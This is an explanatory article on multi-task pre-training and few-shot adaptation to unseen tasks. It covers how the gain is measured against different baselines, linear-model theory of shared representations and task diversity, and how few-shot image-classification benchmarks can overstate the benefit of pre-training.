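# Multi-task pre-training and few-shot generalisation to unseen tasks

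## What is being compared

Multi-task pre-training prepares a machine-learning model for a task with little data. Developers train one neural network on several labelled tasks at once, then adapt it to a new task with a small number of labelled examples. A labelled example is an input paired with the right answer, such as a film review marked "positive" or a molecule marked "toxic". The initial training tasks are the source tasks, and the new task, on which the developers score the adapted model, is the target task.

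*Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2020), a survey of learning from small samples, attributes the scarcity of labels to privacy, safety, ethics and cost. One of its main examples is drug discovery, where new molecules have few clinical records because so many turn out to be toxic, weak or poorly soluble. Labels are also scarce in engineering. The fault-diagnosis system in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) adapts to a new machine with 3 to 5 labelled samples per class. But labelling source tasks costs money too, and *When Multi-Task Learning Meets Partial Supervision* (Fontana, Spratling and Shi, 2023), a review of work on computer vision, lists the extra labelling as one of the drawbacks of training on many tasks. Anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling more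 of the target task and collecting source tasks, and the right choice depends on how much the source tasks help on the target task.

### The two stages

Suppose a law firm wants software that decides whether a contract clause limits one party's liability. A lawyer has labelled 32 clauses. These form the support set, the only examples of the target task that the model may learn from, and the firm scores the model on other clauses. Adapting a model with so few labels, from a handful to a few hundred, is called few-shot adaptation.

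The developers start with three large public datasets unrelated to law. One is for sentiment (is this review positive or negative?), one for question answering (does this passage contain the answer?) and one for inference (does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither?). A single network handles all three tasks. Its large lower part, the shared encoder, turns any text into a vector of features, say 768 numbers. Each task has its own head on top of the encoder, a small set of weights that turns this vector into an answer.

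In the pre-training stage the developers minimise the sum of the errors on all source tasks. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, write this for a simple kind of head:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w_1,\dots,w_T}\ \frac{1}{2n_1T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\bigl(y_{t,i}-\langle w_t,\phi(x_{t,i})\rangle\bigr)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of source tasks (three for the law firm), $n_1$ is the number of examples in each, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its right answer. The encoder is $\phi$, and $w_t$ is the head for task $t$. The angle brackets denote the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Errors on any task change $\phi$, but each head, such as the one for sentiment, changes only with errors on its own task.

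Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, split every source dataset into small batches and shuffle all the batches together. After each batch, they update the encoder and the head of the task that batch came from. They use squared error only for tasks whose answer is a number. For classification they use cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer.

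Adding the losses from different tasks can let tasks with more possible answers dominate the total. A network that guesses blindly between two answers has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while one that guesses blindly among 50,000 words has a loss of about 10.8, so a summarisation task would outweigh a sentiment task. *Muppet* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a study with around 50 source datasets, divides each loss by the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so that blind guessing gives a loss of 1 on every task.

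For the adaptation stage the developers usually discard the three old heads and attach a new one, with random weights, for the liability question. They now have a choice. With a frozen encoder, they keep $\hat\phi$, the encoder from the pre-training stage, exactly as it is and fit only the new head to the $n_2 = 32$ clauses:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{2n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}\bigl(y_i-\langle w,\hat\phi(x_i)\rangle\bigr)^2$$

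That leaves 768 weights to set. The other choice is fine-tuning, which also continues training some or all of the encoder's weights on the clauses. The encoder can then adjust to legal language, but 32 examples are now used to train perhaps a hundred million weights, and the model may memorise the clauses or lose what it had learned before. With a large language model, the user can instead put the labelled clauses into the input, and the model answers for a new clause with its weights unchanged. This is called in-context learning.

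### Where the procedure came from

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, gave the idea its classic form. He trained small networks with one hidden layer shared by all tasks and one output per task. In one experiment, the main task was to predict steering direction from a simulated strip of road image 32 pixels wide. Eight extra outputs predicted other information available from the simulator, such as the positions of the road's edges and centre line. The nine-output network had a steering error of 0.058, which was 15.9% lower than the 0.069 of the best network trained on steering alone with the same images.

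Extra outputs might help for reasons unrelated to the content of their labels, for instance by adding useful noise to the training. To check this, Caruana randomly shuffled the extra labels among the training examples. The advantage disappeared, so it depended on the information in the labels. He also found cases where an extra task hurt performance, and he advised testing the method on each new problem. He called the lack of a good definition of "related" tasks one of the most important open problems in the field, and it remains a difficulty.

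His networks learned the main task and the extra tasks at the same time. In the two-stage procedure, the target task comes only after the source training is over. The modern version of this procedure grew out of self-supervised pre-training, which needs no human labels because the network learns, for example, to predict hidden words in ordinary text. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, took text encoders pre-trained this way, trained them further on one large labelled dataset, and only then fine-tuned them on the target task. For the stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues used nine labelled tasks together, and Aghajanyan and colleagues used dozens. Aghajanyan and colleagues also coined the name pre-finetuning for multi-task training at this stage.

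### Measuring the gain

The gain from multi-task pre-training is a difference between two scores on the target task:

$$G(n)=S_{\text{multi-task}}(n)-S_{\text{alternative}}(n)$$

The comparison is between a model pre-trained on the source tasks and an alternative model prepared some other way, both adapted with the same $n$ target examples. If the law firm's model classifies 84% of new clauses correctly with pre-training on the three source tasks and 79% without it, the gain at 32 examples is 5 points. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing both $n$ and how the alternative model was prepared.

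An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much $n$ matters. They compared BERT, a text encoder with only self-supervised pre-training, with their own model, which was the same encoder after further training on the nine source tasks. The target task was SciTail, a dataset of two-way questions about whether a sentence from the web supports a scientific statement. The scores are averages over five random draws of the training examples.

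| Target examples | Self-supervised only (% correct) | With nine source tasks (% correct) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 30.7 |
| 235 | 82.2 | 88.3 | 6.1 |
| 2,359 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 0.6 |
| 23,596 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 1.4 |

With 23 examples, BERT does about as well as a coin toss, and pre-training on the source tasks raises its score by 30 points. The gain shrinks to less than one point with a hundred times as many examples.

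The gain can also be negative: the target score is sometimes worse with the source tasks than without them, which is called negative transfer. Phang and colleagues found both gain and loss from the same source task, an inference dataset called MNLI with 393,000 sentence pairs. With at most 1,000 target examples, training on MNLI first raised accuracy on RTE, a small inference dataset, from 69.0 to 82.7, but lowered the score on CoLA, where the model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical, from 54.0 to 44.0 (on a correlation scale with a maximum of 100). Each score is the best of 20 runs on the validation data, so the scores with and without MNLI are both higher than a typical run would give.

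The measured gain from pre-training also depends on training settings. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, fine-tuned small networks on twenty examples of a new task about permutations. Pre-training on sixteen other permutation tasks gained 11.7 points over starting from random weights when both networks used a small learning rate (the size of each training step), and 3.0 points when both used a rate thirty times larger. Their original experiment used a different rate for each network, which made it hard to tell what the pre-training had contributed.

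### Four alternatives

Published gains often look comparable and aren't, because the alternatives differ. Four are common, and for the law firm they would look like this:

| Alternative | What the firm learns from the gain |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch: random weights, then the 32 clauses | Whether any preparation beats none |
| Self-supervised pre-training alone, then the 32 clauses | Whether the source labels add anything to what the encoder got from raw text |
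| Pre-training on one source task, say inference | Whether further source tasks are worth collecting once it has a good one |
| The same amount of source data from fewer tasks | Whether variety of tasks helps, apart from the amount of data |

Some reported improvements involve none of these. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* reports that, in its machinery experiments, fine-tuning on 3 to 5 samples per class substantially raised accuracy in nearly all cases, though only a little on two of the datasets. As worded, that result compares the pre-trained model before and after fine-tuning. It is evidence that the few target samples helped, but it does not show how much the pre-training helped.

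Training from scratch is normally the weakest baseline, and for text it is hardly a realistic option because good self-supervised encoders are free to download. Such an encoder is a more demanding baseline. *PermuFormer* (2026), which pre-trains a small network on many permutation problems, includes a comparison with a network that had general language training, to test whether the specialised tasks were needed at all.

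Training on one well-chosen source task can help almost as much as training on many. On the RTE test set, with all of the roughly 2,500 RTE training examples, BERT alone scored 70.1 in both papers that used it. Phang and colleagues reached 80.1 after training on MNLI only, and Liu and colleagues reached 81.4 after training on nine tasks. Training on the nine tasks therefore gained 11.3 points over self-supervised pre-training but only 1.3 points over a single source task. The comparison across the two papers is rough, because the heads differed and RTE itself was among the nine tasks, but it suggests that most of the benefit on RTE came from seeing a lot of inference data.

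A model trained on several tasks may beat a model trained on one because of the variety of tasks or simply because it saw more data. Suppose each of the law firm's three datasets has 100,000 examples. A model trained on all three sees 300,000 examples, while a model trained on inference alone sees 100,000. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison at equal data, with 300,000 inference examples on one side and 100,000 examples of each kind on the other. The study by Aghajanyan and colleagues of how the number of tasks matters does not separate them, because each larger collection contains all the datasets of the smaller ones, so the number of examples grows with the number of tasks.

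Meng and colleagues point out that when the number of tasks doubles, an experimenter can hold fixed either the total amount of training or the number of examples per task, but not both. They fixed the total, so each task in their larger mixtures got less training. *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (2023) studies the same trade-off for images, with classes in place of tasks. It fixes the pre-training set at 50,000 or 100,000 samples and varies how many classes share it. ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes was not the best number at either size.

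An equal-data comparison can also mislead if the single task is a poor match for the target, because the mixture may do better merely by containing the one dataset that is relevant. A fair version would try each source task as the single one and would also vary the tasks in the mixture. Researchers hope to find an effect of task diversity, meaning how many different features the source tasks together force the encoder to learn. A second collection of film reviews adds data but almost no diversity, whereas adding an inference task to a sentiment task probably adds a good deal of both.

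### Three meanings of "unseen"

An unseen task is a target task that was not among the source tasks. People disagree about how different it must be from the source tasks, and they use the word "unseen" in at least three ways.

The weakest sense of "unseen" is new examples of a known task, as when a model trained on film reviews is tested on new ones. This tests ordinary generalisation. *Efficient Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Task Learning through Task-Adaptive Low-Rank Representation* (2025) sensibly treats this case separately in its experiments, under the label "unseen data".

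A new dataset in a known format requires more generalisation. If the lawyer phrases the problem as "does it follow from this clause that the tenant pays for repairs?", the wording and subject are new, but the model has answered inference questions before. SciTail was a target of this kind because the nine source tasks included several inference datasets, so the 30-point gain on it at 23 examples belongs to this easier setting.

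A new kind of task is the hardest case. The lawyer might want a score from 0 to 10 for how one-sided a clause is, when no source task had a numerical answer. The image benchmark *Meta Omnium* (2023) tests this by keeping all regression tasks, where the answer is a quantity, out of the source set. It also scores new classes in familiar datasets separately from new datasets. For text, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) reserves 12 whole categories, 154 tasks in all, for testing.

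Many papers use "unseen" more loosely. The "unseen tasks" in *Efficient Knowledge Transfer* are supposed to bring new task types, yet they include the Chinese inference dataset OCNLI, while another Chinese inference dataset, CMNLI, is a source task. *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength* (2026) has a similar set of targets but acknowledges that their task types and domains can overlap with those of the source tasks. The law firm's original question is also hard to classify, because sorting clauses into two groups has the same format as sorting reviews into two groups, and whether that makes it a known type of task depends on how narrowly task types are defined.

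The choice of test tasks affects results. *OPT-IML* (2022) increased the number of training tasks for a language model with 30 billion parameters and measured its performance on three groups of test tasks. Scores rose on tasks from categories that were wholly or partly absent from training, but did not change on tasks from categories that training fully covered.

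## A simple model in which the benefit can be proved

We would like to know where gains like the 30 points on SciTail come from and how large a gain to expect on another target task. Both questions can be answered in a page if the output of every task is a weighted sum of its inputs.

### The model

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and the right answer on task $t$ is

$$y=(Bw_t)\cdot x+\text{noise}$$

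$B$ is a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns that all tasks share, and $w_t$ is a list of $k$ weights specific to task $t$. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For text tasks, the input might be $d=1{,}000$ word counts, with the answers to all the tasks depending on only $k=10$ combinations of those counts. The shared encoder computes these combinations, and $w_t$ is the head.

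A learner with no prior knowledge has to estimate all $d$ entries of $Bw_t$. For every task, though, $Bw_t$ is a combination of the same $k$ columns of $B$, so it lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace. A learner who already knows that subspace only has to estimate $k$ numbers. Many different tables $B$ give the same subspace and the same answers, so "finding $B$" means finding the subspace.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the entries of $x$ be independent with variance 1, each list $Bw_t$ have Euclidean length 1, and the noise have variance 1. The error below is the expected squared error minus the noise variance, so perfect weights have an error of 0 and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

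### How the source tasks locate the subspace

Take $T=50$ source tasks with $n=10{,}000$ examples each and a target task with $m=50$ examples. ($n$ and $m$ are the $n_1$ and $n_2$ of the earlier formulas.) One procedure, which Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, analyse, goes like this:

1. Fit each source task on its own by least squares. Each of its 1,000 estimated weights is off by a random amount with variance of about $1/n=0.0001$, so the whole list has a squared error of about 0.1.
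2. Stack the 50 lists into a table with 50 rows. Without noise, every row would lie in the same 10-dimensional subspace.
3. Find the 10 directions along which the rows are longest in total. If the source tasks use the shared features evenly, the true weights contribute a total squared length of 50/10 = 5 along each shared direction. The noise contributes about 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 along a typical direction, so the shared directions stand out clearly.
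4. Keep those 10 directions as the encoder, and fit the 10 head weights of the target task on its 50 examples.

No single source task could do this, since each one shows only one direction in the subspace. When the inputs are correlated, the noise is larger in some directions than in others and can skew the result, so Cai and colleagues rescale the estimates before stacking them. Du and colleagues instead analyse finding the same subspace by minimising the joint loss of the previous section, as developers do with real networks.

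### The error rate and a worked example

Least squares with $p$ unknown numbers and $N$ examples has an error of about $p/N$ at noise variance 1, because each unknown contributes about $1/N$. Training from scratch on the target task therefore has an error of about $d/m$. With the subspace known, the error falls to $k/m$. The subspace itself takes about $kd$ numbers to describe, and all $nT$ source examples help to pin them down, which adds an error of about $kd/(nT)$. The comparison is

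$$\underbrace{\frac{kd}{nT}}_{\text{encoder error}}+\underbrace{\frac{k}{m}}_{\text{head error}}\qquad\text{against}\qquad\frac{d}{m}$$

With the numbers above, the encoder error is 10 × 1,000 / 500,000 = 0.02 and the head error is 10/50 = 0.2, for a total of 0.22. Training from scratch has error $1{,}000/m$, so it needs roughly 4,500 target examples to reach the same total. Pre-training on the source tasks therefore saves about 4,450 target labels.

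This counting argument is not a proof, but Du and colleagues proved a bound of the same form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the error averaged over possible target tasks is at most

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{kd\,\log(\kappa n)}{c\,nT}+\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\kappa$ compares the largest and smallest input variance in any direction, and $c$ measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. The worked example drops the constant and the logarithms. With $\kappa=c=1$, the logarithm of $n$ is about 9, and including it at face value would raise the encoder error from 0.02 to 0.18. The logarithm may come from the method of proof, because Cai and colleagues have since used the stacking procedure to prove a rate for linear regression without it. The bound is for an average target task. For one fixed target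 task, Du and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which gives about 0.41 with the same numbers.

The rate $d/m$ is also only approximate. With 50 examples it gives an error of 20, far worse than always answering zero. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) gives an exact formula for the error of least squares from scratch. At 50 examples the error is 1.00, so the learner has gained nothing from them. Above $d$ examples the formula is $d/(m-d)$, which moves the break-even point from 4,500 to about 5,500. The rough rates are right only to an order of magnitude.

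Earlier guarantees were weaker. According to Du and colleagues, Baxter (2000) gave the first analysis of this kind, and Maurer and colleagues (2016) obtained an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}+1/\sqrt{m}$ for source tasks drawn at random from a pool. That bound is the same whether each source task has 10,000 examples or a million. A random draw of tasks may miss a feature that the target needs, however many examples each task has, so a better bound requires an assumption about which tasks were drawn.

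### Task diversity

The proof assumes that the source tasks are diverse. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, observe that if no source task uses some feature, the source data cannot distinguish the right encoder from one that gets that feature wrong. In the linear model, the source weight lists $w_1,\dots,w_T$ must therefore span all $k$ directions. That takes at least $k$ source tasks, and Du and colleagues assume at least $2k$.

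Source tasks can span the features to different degrees, which Tripuraneni and colleagues measure with a number $\nu$. They call the source tasks $(\nu,\epsilon)$-diverse if, for any wrong encoder, the worst loss on a new task is at most $1/\nu$ times the average loss on the source tasks, plus a small $\epsilon$. In the linear model, $\nu$ depends on how strongly the source tasks use their least-used direction. If they use 10 features evenly, $\nu$ is about 1/10.

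Cai and colleagues show how uneven use of the shared features increases the error. Suppose there are two shared features, and 49 of the 50 source tasks depend on one while a single task depends on the other. The encoder error is then about 0.1, compared with about 0.004 if the features were used evenly. A learner would get the same error of 0.1 from the single task's 10,000 examples alone, because the other 49 tasks don't help it find the rare feature. (The older upper bounds were above 1 in this case, so they guaranteed nothing.) The even and uneven collections have the same number of tasks and examples, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by counting either.

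Now suppose the target task's true weight list makes an angle of 30 degrees with the subspace, so the task depends partly on something outside it. The part of the weight list outside the subspace has a squared length of $\sin^2 30°=0.25$. A frozen encoder discards the part of the input outside the subspace, so no amount of target data removes the resulting error of 0.25. Tahir and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a network that has learned one source task perfectly.

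| Target examples $m$ | Frozen encoder, target inside the subspace | Frozen encoder, target 30° outside | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1.00 (exact formula) |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| 3,700 | 0.023 | 0.273 | 0.270 |
| 20,000 | 0.021 | 0.271 | 0.05 |

Apart from the entry at 50 examples, the last column uses the rough rate $d/m$. At these rates, training from scratch overtakes the mismatched encoder at about 3,700 target examples, or about 4,700 with the exact formula. It also overtakes the encoder on a perfectly covered target, at about 49,500 examples, because the encoder error of 0.02 remains while the encoder is frozen. So a few-shot experiment and a larger one can give opposite but correct results about whether the same encoder helps.

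The table also shows why the mismatch is easy to miss. At 50 examples, the mismatched encoder is about twice as bad as the matched one but still far better than training from scratch, so the pre-training would look like a success to anyone who made only the second comparison.

### Starting from a self-supervised encoder

The linear model has no self-supervised stage. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2024) include one in *Towards Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Models via Multitask Finetuning*, where they compare a self-supervised encoder with and without pre-finetuning.

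Besides the pre-training loss, their bound on the target loss depends on diversity, defined much as above, and on what they call consistency, a penalty $\kappa$ (unrelated to the $\kappa$ of Du and colleagues) for how far the best encoder for the source tasks is from the best encoder for the target. Pre-finetuning shrinks the part of the bound that comes from the pre-training loss, provided there are enough source tasks and enough source examples in total. There is a trade-off between diversity and consistency. In a small linear example, if the source tasks use $k_C$ features and the target needs one of them, the guaranteed diversity is about $0.83/(k_C-1)$, and the penalty can be as large as $1-\sqrt{1/k_C}$. A wider collection of source tasks is more likely to include the needed feature, but its guarantee for that feature is weaker.

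Xu and colleagues compare two upper bounds on error. This does not prove that pre-finetuning helps, because the method with the lower bound can still have the higher error. Their target loss also assumes the best possible head, so it leaves out the difficulty of fitting one from a few examples.

The experiments tested a small version of DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, with one labelled image per class. Fine-tuning on many source tasks raised its accuracy on DomainNet (images in several styles, such as photographs and sketches) from 52.3% to 61.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning with one classification head reached 54.5%. On miniImageNet, where a larger DINOv2 already scored 90.6%, the gain was about 2 points. The source tasks used the training classes of the same dataset as the target, so the target classes were new but came from a familiar dataset, which is one of the easier senses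 of "unseen". Accuracy depended on the total number of source examples, and the number of images per class in each source task had little effect, as the theory implies once there are enough tasks.

Xu and colleagues also used the theory to choose source tasks. Their algorithm ranks candidates by similarity to the target and keeps adding them until coverage stops improving. With DINOv2 as the model and handwritten characters as the target, the chosen tasks gave 81.7% accuracy, against 62.1% for a random choice. With flowers as the target, both gave about 98.6%, within 0.1 points of each other.

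### Several separately trained models

Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, study the case where a developer has the source models but not the source data. The source models are trained separately, with no shared encoder. The weights of each source task equal a transformed copy of the target's weights plus random deviations. The learner fits the target data with a penalty for moving away from each source model.

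Their baseline is ridge regression on the target data alone, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is tuned as well as possible, so this baseline is harder to beat than plain least squares. For a simple case, they derive the condition under which the source models beat it. In one example, the target weights have an expected squared length of 1, each source task deviates from them by a squared length of 0.5, and the source labels have noise of variance 0.5. Each source model has 128 weights and only 64 training examples. The harmful side of the condition, which combines the deviation and the label noise, is about 1.5. The helpful side is 1 with one source model and 2.5 with two. So one source model hurts and two help, because the deviations and the noise differ between models and partly cancel.

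Adding source models does not remove an error they all share. A model with more weights than examples, fitted in the usual way, has weights that are too small on average, here by a factor of 64/128. Boharon and Dar prove that even with an unlimited number of such models the target error stays above the best possible value. Correcting for the shrinkage removes this obstacle when the source and target weights agree up to random deviations. But it also amplifies noise, so it can help only with more than $1+d/\tilde n$ models, where $\tilde n$ is the number of examples per source, which means at least four models in the example.

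### How far the assumptions hold

The analysis above assumes that one small set of features serves every task exactly. Tripuraneni and colleagues allow the encoder to be a deep network, and Du and colleagues show that the number of features need not be small as long as the source weights concentrate in a few directions. But the right encoder must still be one the network can represent. When the shared features only partly cover the target, the error increases by an amount like the 0.25 above or the leftover $\epsilon$ in the definition of diversity.

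**Similar inputs.** For linear encoders, Du and colleagues let the input distributions differ, but every direction in which the target inputs vary must also vary in the source inputs. The encoder error grows as $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest ratio of source variance to target variance in any direction. If the source inputs have only a tenth of the target's variance in some direction, the encoder error rises from 0.02 to 0.2. For general encoders, they assume that all tasks have the same input distribution, as Tripuraneni and colleagues do. Film reviews and contract clauses clearly have different distributions, so the theory does not cover the law firm's case, though it may still describe it roughly.

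**Well-optimised training.** The bound of Du and colleagues applies to the encoder that minimises the joint loss, but that loss is not convex, so gradient descent might stop at a worse encoder. Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning…*, largely resolve this problem for linear encoders. They run plain gradient descent from random weights until it is close to the best solution, then add a regularisation term and continue. Up to logarithmic factors, the average error on the source tasks is then $kd/(nT)$, which is the best any method can achieve. The proof requires many well-spread examples for each source task.

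The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, give the first proof that gradient-based training on many tasks finds the shared features in a nonlinear network. Their tasks are yes-or-no questions that depend on the signs of $r$ hidden features. Because they adjust the heads before the encoder, each encoder update pulls together the representations of inputs that have the same label on a task and pushes apart those of inputs that don't. Inputs that agree on all $r$ features always have the same label, while other pairs have the same label on only half the tasks, so over many tasks the encoder keeps only the true features. The number of target examples needed afterwards does not depend on $d$. They also prove that pre-training on one randomly chosen task is not enough.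 However, the encoder's error includes a factor of $2^r$, which is 8 for three features and more than 1,000 for ten.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, study very wide networks pre-trained on one source task. In the linear case, pre-training an encoder on plentiful source data and then freezing it never hurts, and the benefit depends on how well the source and target weights are aligned. When source data is scarce, the encoder's features absorb the noise in that data, which can cause negative transfer. It is then often better to keep training the encoder on the target task. How well this works may depend on the network's initial weights. For a simple class of linear networks, Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derives exact errors and finds that smaller initial weights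 in the earlier layers let fine-tuning both reuse and refine the pre-trained features.

### Predictions for experiments

The linear model is too simple to predict accuracies for real networks, but it does imply patterns that an experiment could contradict:

- The gain should be largest with the fewest target examples and shrink as they accumulate. The SciTail scores fit this loosely, although Liu and colleagues compared against a self-supervised encoder instead of training from scratch.
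- With a frozen encoder, accuracy on the target should level off below what a model trained on plenty of target data can reach. The worse the source tasks cover the target, the sooner that should happen.
- Once the source tasks cover the target's features, 50 tasks with 10,000 examples each should do about as well as 100 tasks with 5,000. If a feature is missing, more examples of the same tasks should not help, and one new task that uses it might.
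- Adding 40 more sentiment datasets should do little for a target that depends on a feature only one source task uses.
- Harm should be most common where the source data are scarce or the target data are plentiful, and fine-tuning the encoder should repair more of it than training a new head.

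## How the test protocol changes the answer: few-shot image classification

In the linear model, a short calculation gives the error with and without pre-training. Experimenters have to estimate both errors, and their estimates depend on which images the model learns from, how the developers choose its settings and how often they repeat the test. Researchers in few-shot image classification have measured many of these effects, and several are as large as the gains papers report.

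### Episodes

The usual test consists of many small classification problems called episodes. For each one, the experimenter draws $n$ classes from a dataset and $k$ labelled images of each class. These $n\times k$ images are the support set. The experimenter then scores the model on other images of the same classes, called the query set. This is an $n$-way $k$-shot test. In a 5-way 1-shot episode, the model has five labelled images, one per class, and random guessing scores 20% on average. The reported accuracy is an average over hundreds or thousands of episodes.

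Three datasets are common. miniImageNet has 60,000 colour photographs in 100 classes, and CIFAR-FS has the same numbers of images and classes at a lower resolution. Both are usually split into 64 classes for pre-training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021, *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*). Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In all three, the test classes are new to the model but come from the same dataset as the pre-training classes. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, object that the pre-training and test classes can be very alike, since miniImageNet contains pairs as close as house finch and robin.

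Developers often pre-train on episodes too, and this is a form of multi-task pre-training. Topollai and Choromanska (2025), in *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{|T|}\mathcal{L}\bigl(Q_i,\ \mathcal{A}(\theta,S_i)\bigr)$$

Here $S_i$ and $Q_i$ are the support and query sets of training episode $i$, $\theta$ holds the shared weights, and $\mathcal{A}$ adapts them to the episode. The loss is a sum over tasks, like the joint loss for the law firm's three datasets, but the model builds a new head for each episode from its support set. One design, Prototypical Networks, does this by averaging the feature vectors of each class's support images and assigning a query image to the class with the nearest average. Only the encoder carries over between episodes, so its features have to suit all of them.

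From 64 classes one can form about 7.6 million different sets of five, but this number overstates their diversity because they all draw on the same 64 classes. In a miniImageNet experiment in *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (2020), a small network scored 55.9% on 5-way 1-shot episodes after training on the full range of tasks and 53.3% after training on only 13 tasks, which could include every class at least once. Cutting the query images from 600 to 5 per class lowered the score more, to 49.9%. The smaller loss from cutting tasks fits the linear model, in which extra tasks stop helping once the existing ones cover the features.

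Training an ordinary classifier on all 64 classes at once is multi-task pre-training in a similar sense, since each class has its own output weights on top of shared features. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues cite studies in which this simpler method matches or beats episodic training, particularly when there are many classes.

### Same dataset, another dataset or no pre-training

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how much the usual benchmarks gain from having pre-training and test classes in one dataset. They used miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, Omniglot, three sets of characters from Greek, Egyptian and Korean texts, a set of musical symbols and a set of medical scans. On each they tested three small networks (Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks), all of which classify a query image by comparing it with the support images. There were four ways to prepare a network:

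- No pre-training, which means training from scratch on the episode's support set.
- In-domain pre-training on other classes of the target's own dataset, as in the usual benchmarks.
- Out-of-domain pre-training on one of the other seven datasets, with its labels.
- Label-free pre-training on one of the other seven datasets, without its labels.

Each pre-training run lasted 4,000 episodes, and each test covered another 4,000. The tests had 5 or 20 classes, with 1, 5 or 10 images per class. The researchers repeated everything with five random seeds.

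In-domain pre-training raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points over no pre-training, and out-of-domain pre-training raised it by 23.75. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the 9.66-point difference an "optimistic bias" of the usual protocol. The difference varies a lot by target dataset. On the character and music datasets, in-domain pre-training gained roughly 37 to 46 points and clearly beat pre-training on other datasets, but its advantage was 2.98 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.02 on miniImageNet.

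On Omniglot with 5 classes and 1 image per class, in-domain pre-training reached 62.3% accuracy, while pre-training on the seven other datasets averaged 43.4%. With 20 classes and 5 images per class, the figures were 61.7% and 53.8%, but the seven sources ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, so the best one beat in-domain pre-training by about 11 points. A suitable source can therefore do much better than the average, but the wrong one can do harm. In the 20-class tests on natural photographs, out-of-domain pre-training was on average worse than no pre-training.

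The 9.66-point gap was also measured on networks that were not fine-tuned on the support set after pre-training. Fine-tuning added 7.69 points after out-of-domain pre-training and only 1.37 after in-domain pre-training. Adding these to the earlier gains narrows the gap to about 3.3 points. This figure is rough because the averages depend on how the runs are weighted (an appendix that averages over all pairs of source and target gives an out-of-domain gain of 20.35 instead of 23.75). Still, much of the disadvantage of out-of-domain pre-training seems to disappear once the network can adjust its encoder to the target, as the theory in the last section would suggest.

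**Pre-training without labels.** The more successful of the two label-free methods treats every unlabelled image as its own class. The support set contains slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the image, and the original is the query. After fine-tuning, this method gained 27.71 points over no pre-training, compared with 27.97 for pre-training on the same sources with their labels. The human labels therefore added about a quarter of a point on average, which comparing the label-free method only with training from scratch would not show. The second method, which groups similar images and uses the groups as classes, gained 24.98 points.

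**Choosing a source.** Since the source matters so much, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tried to predict the best one before any pre-training. For each pair of datasets, they measured similarity in several ways, such as the difference in brightness or the overlap between the two sets of images in a feature space. They used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined scores, and kept the score that correlated best with the observed gains (a correlation of about 0.75). The source it ranked first fell short of the best source by a median of 1.37 points. Choosing a source of the same broad kind, such as handwriting for handwriting, fell short by a median of 2.41 points, with bigger misses on some targets. The researchers tuned the combined score on gains from these same datasets and describe no test on held-out targets, so it may well do worse on a new dataset.

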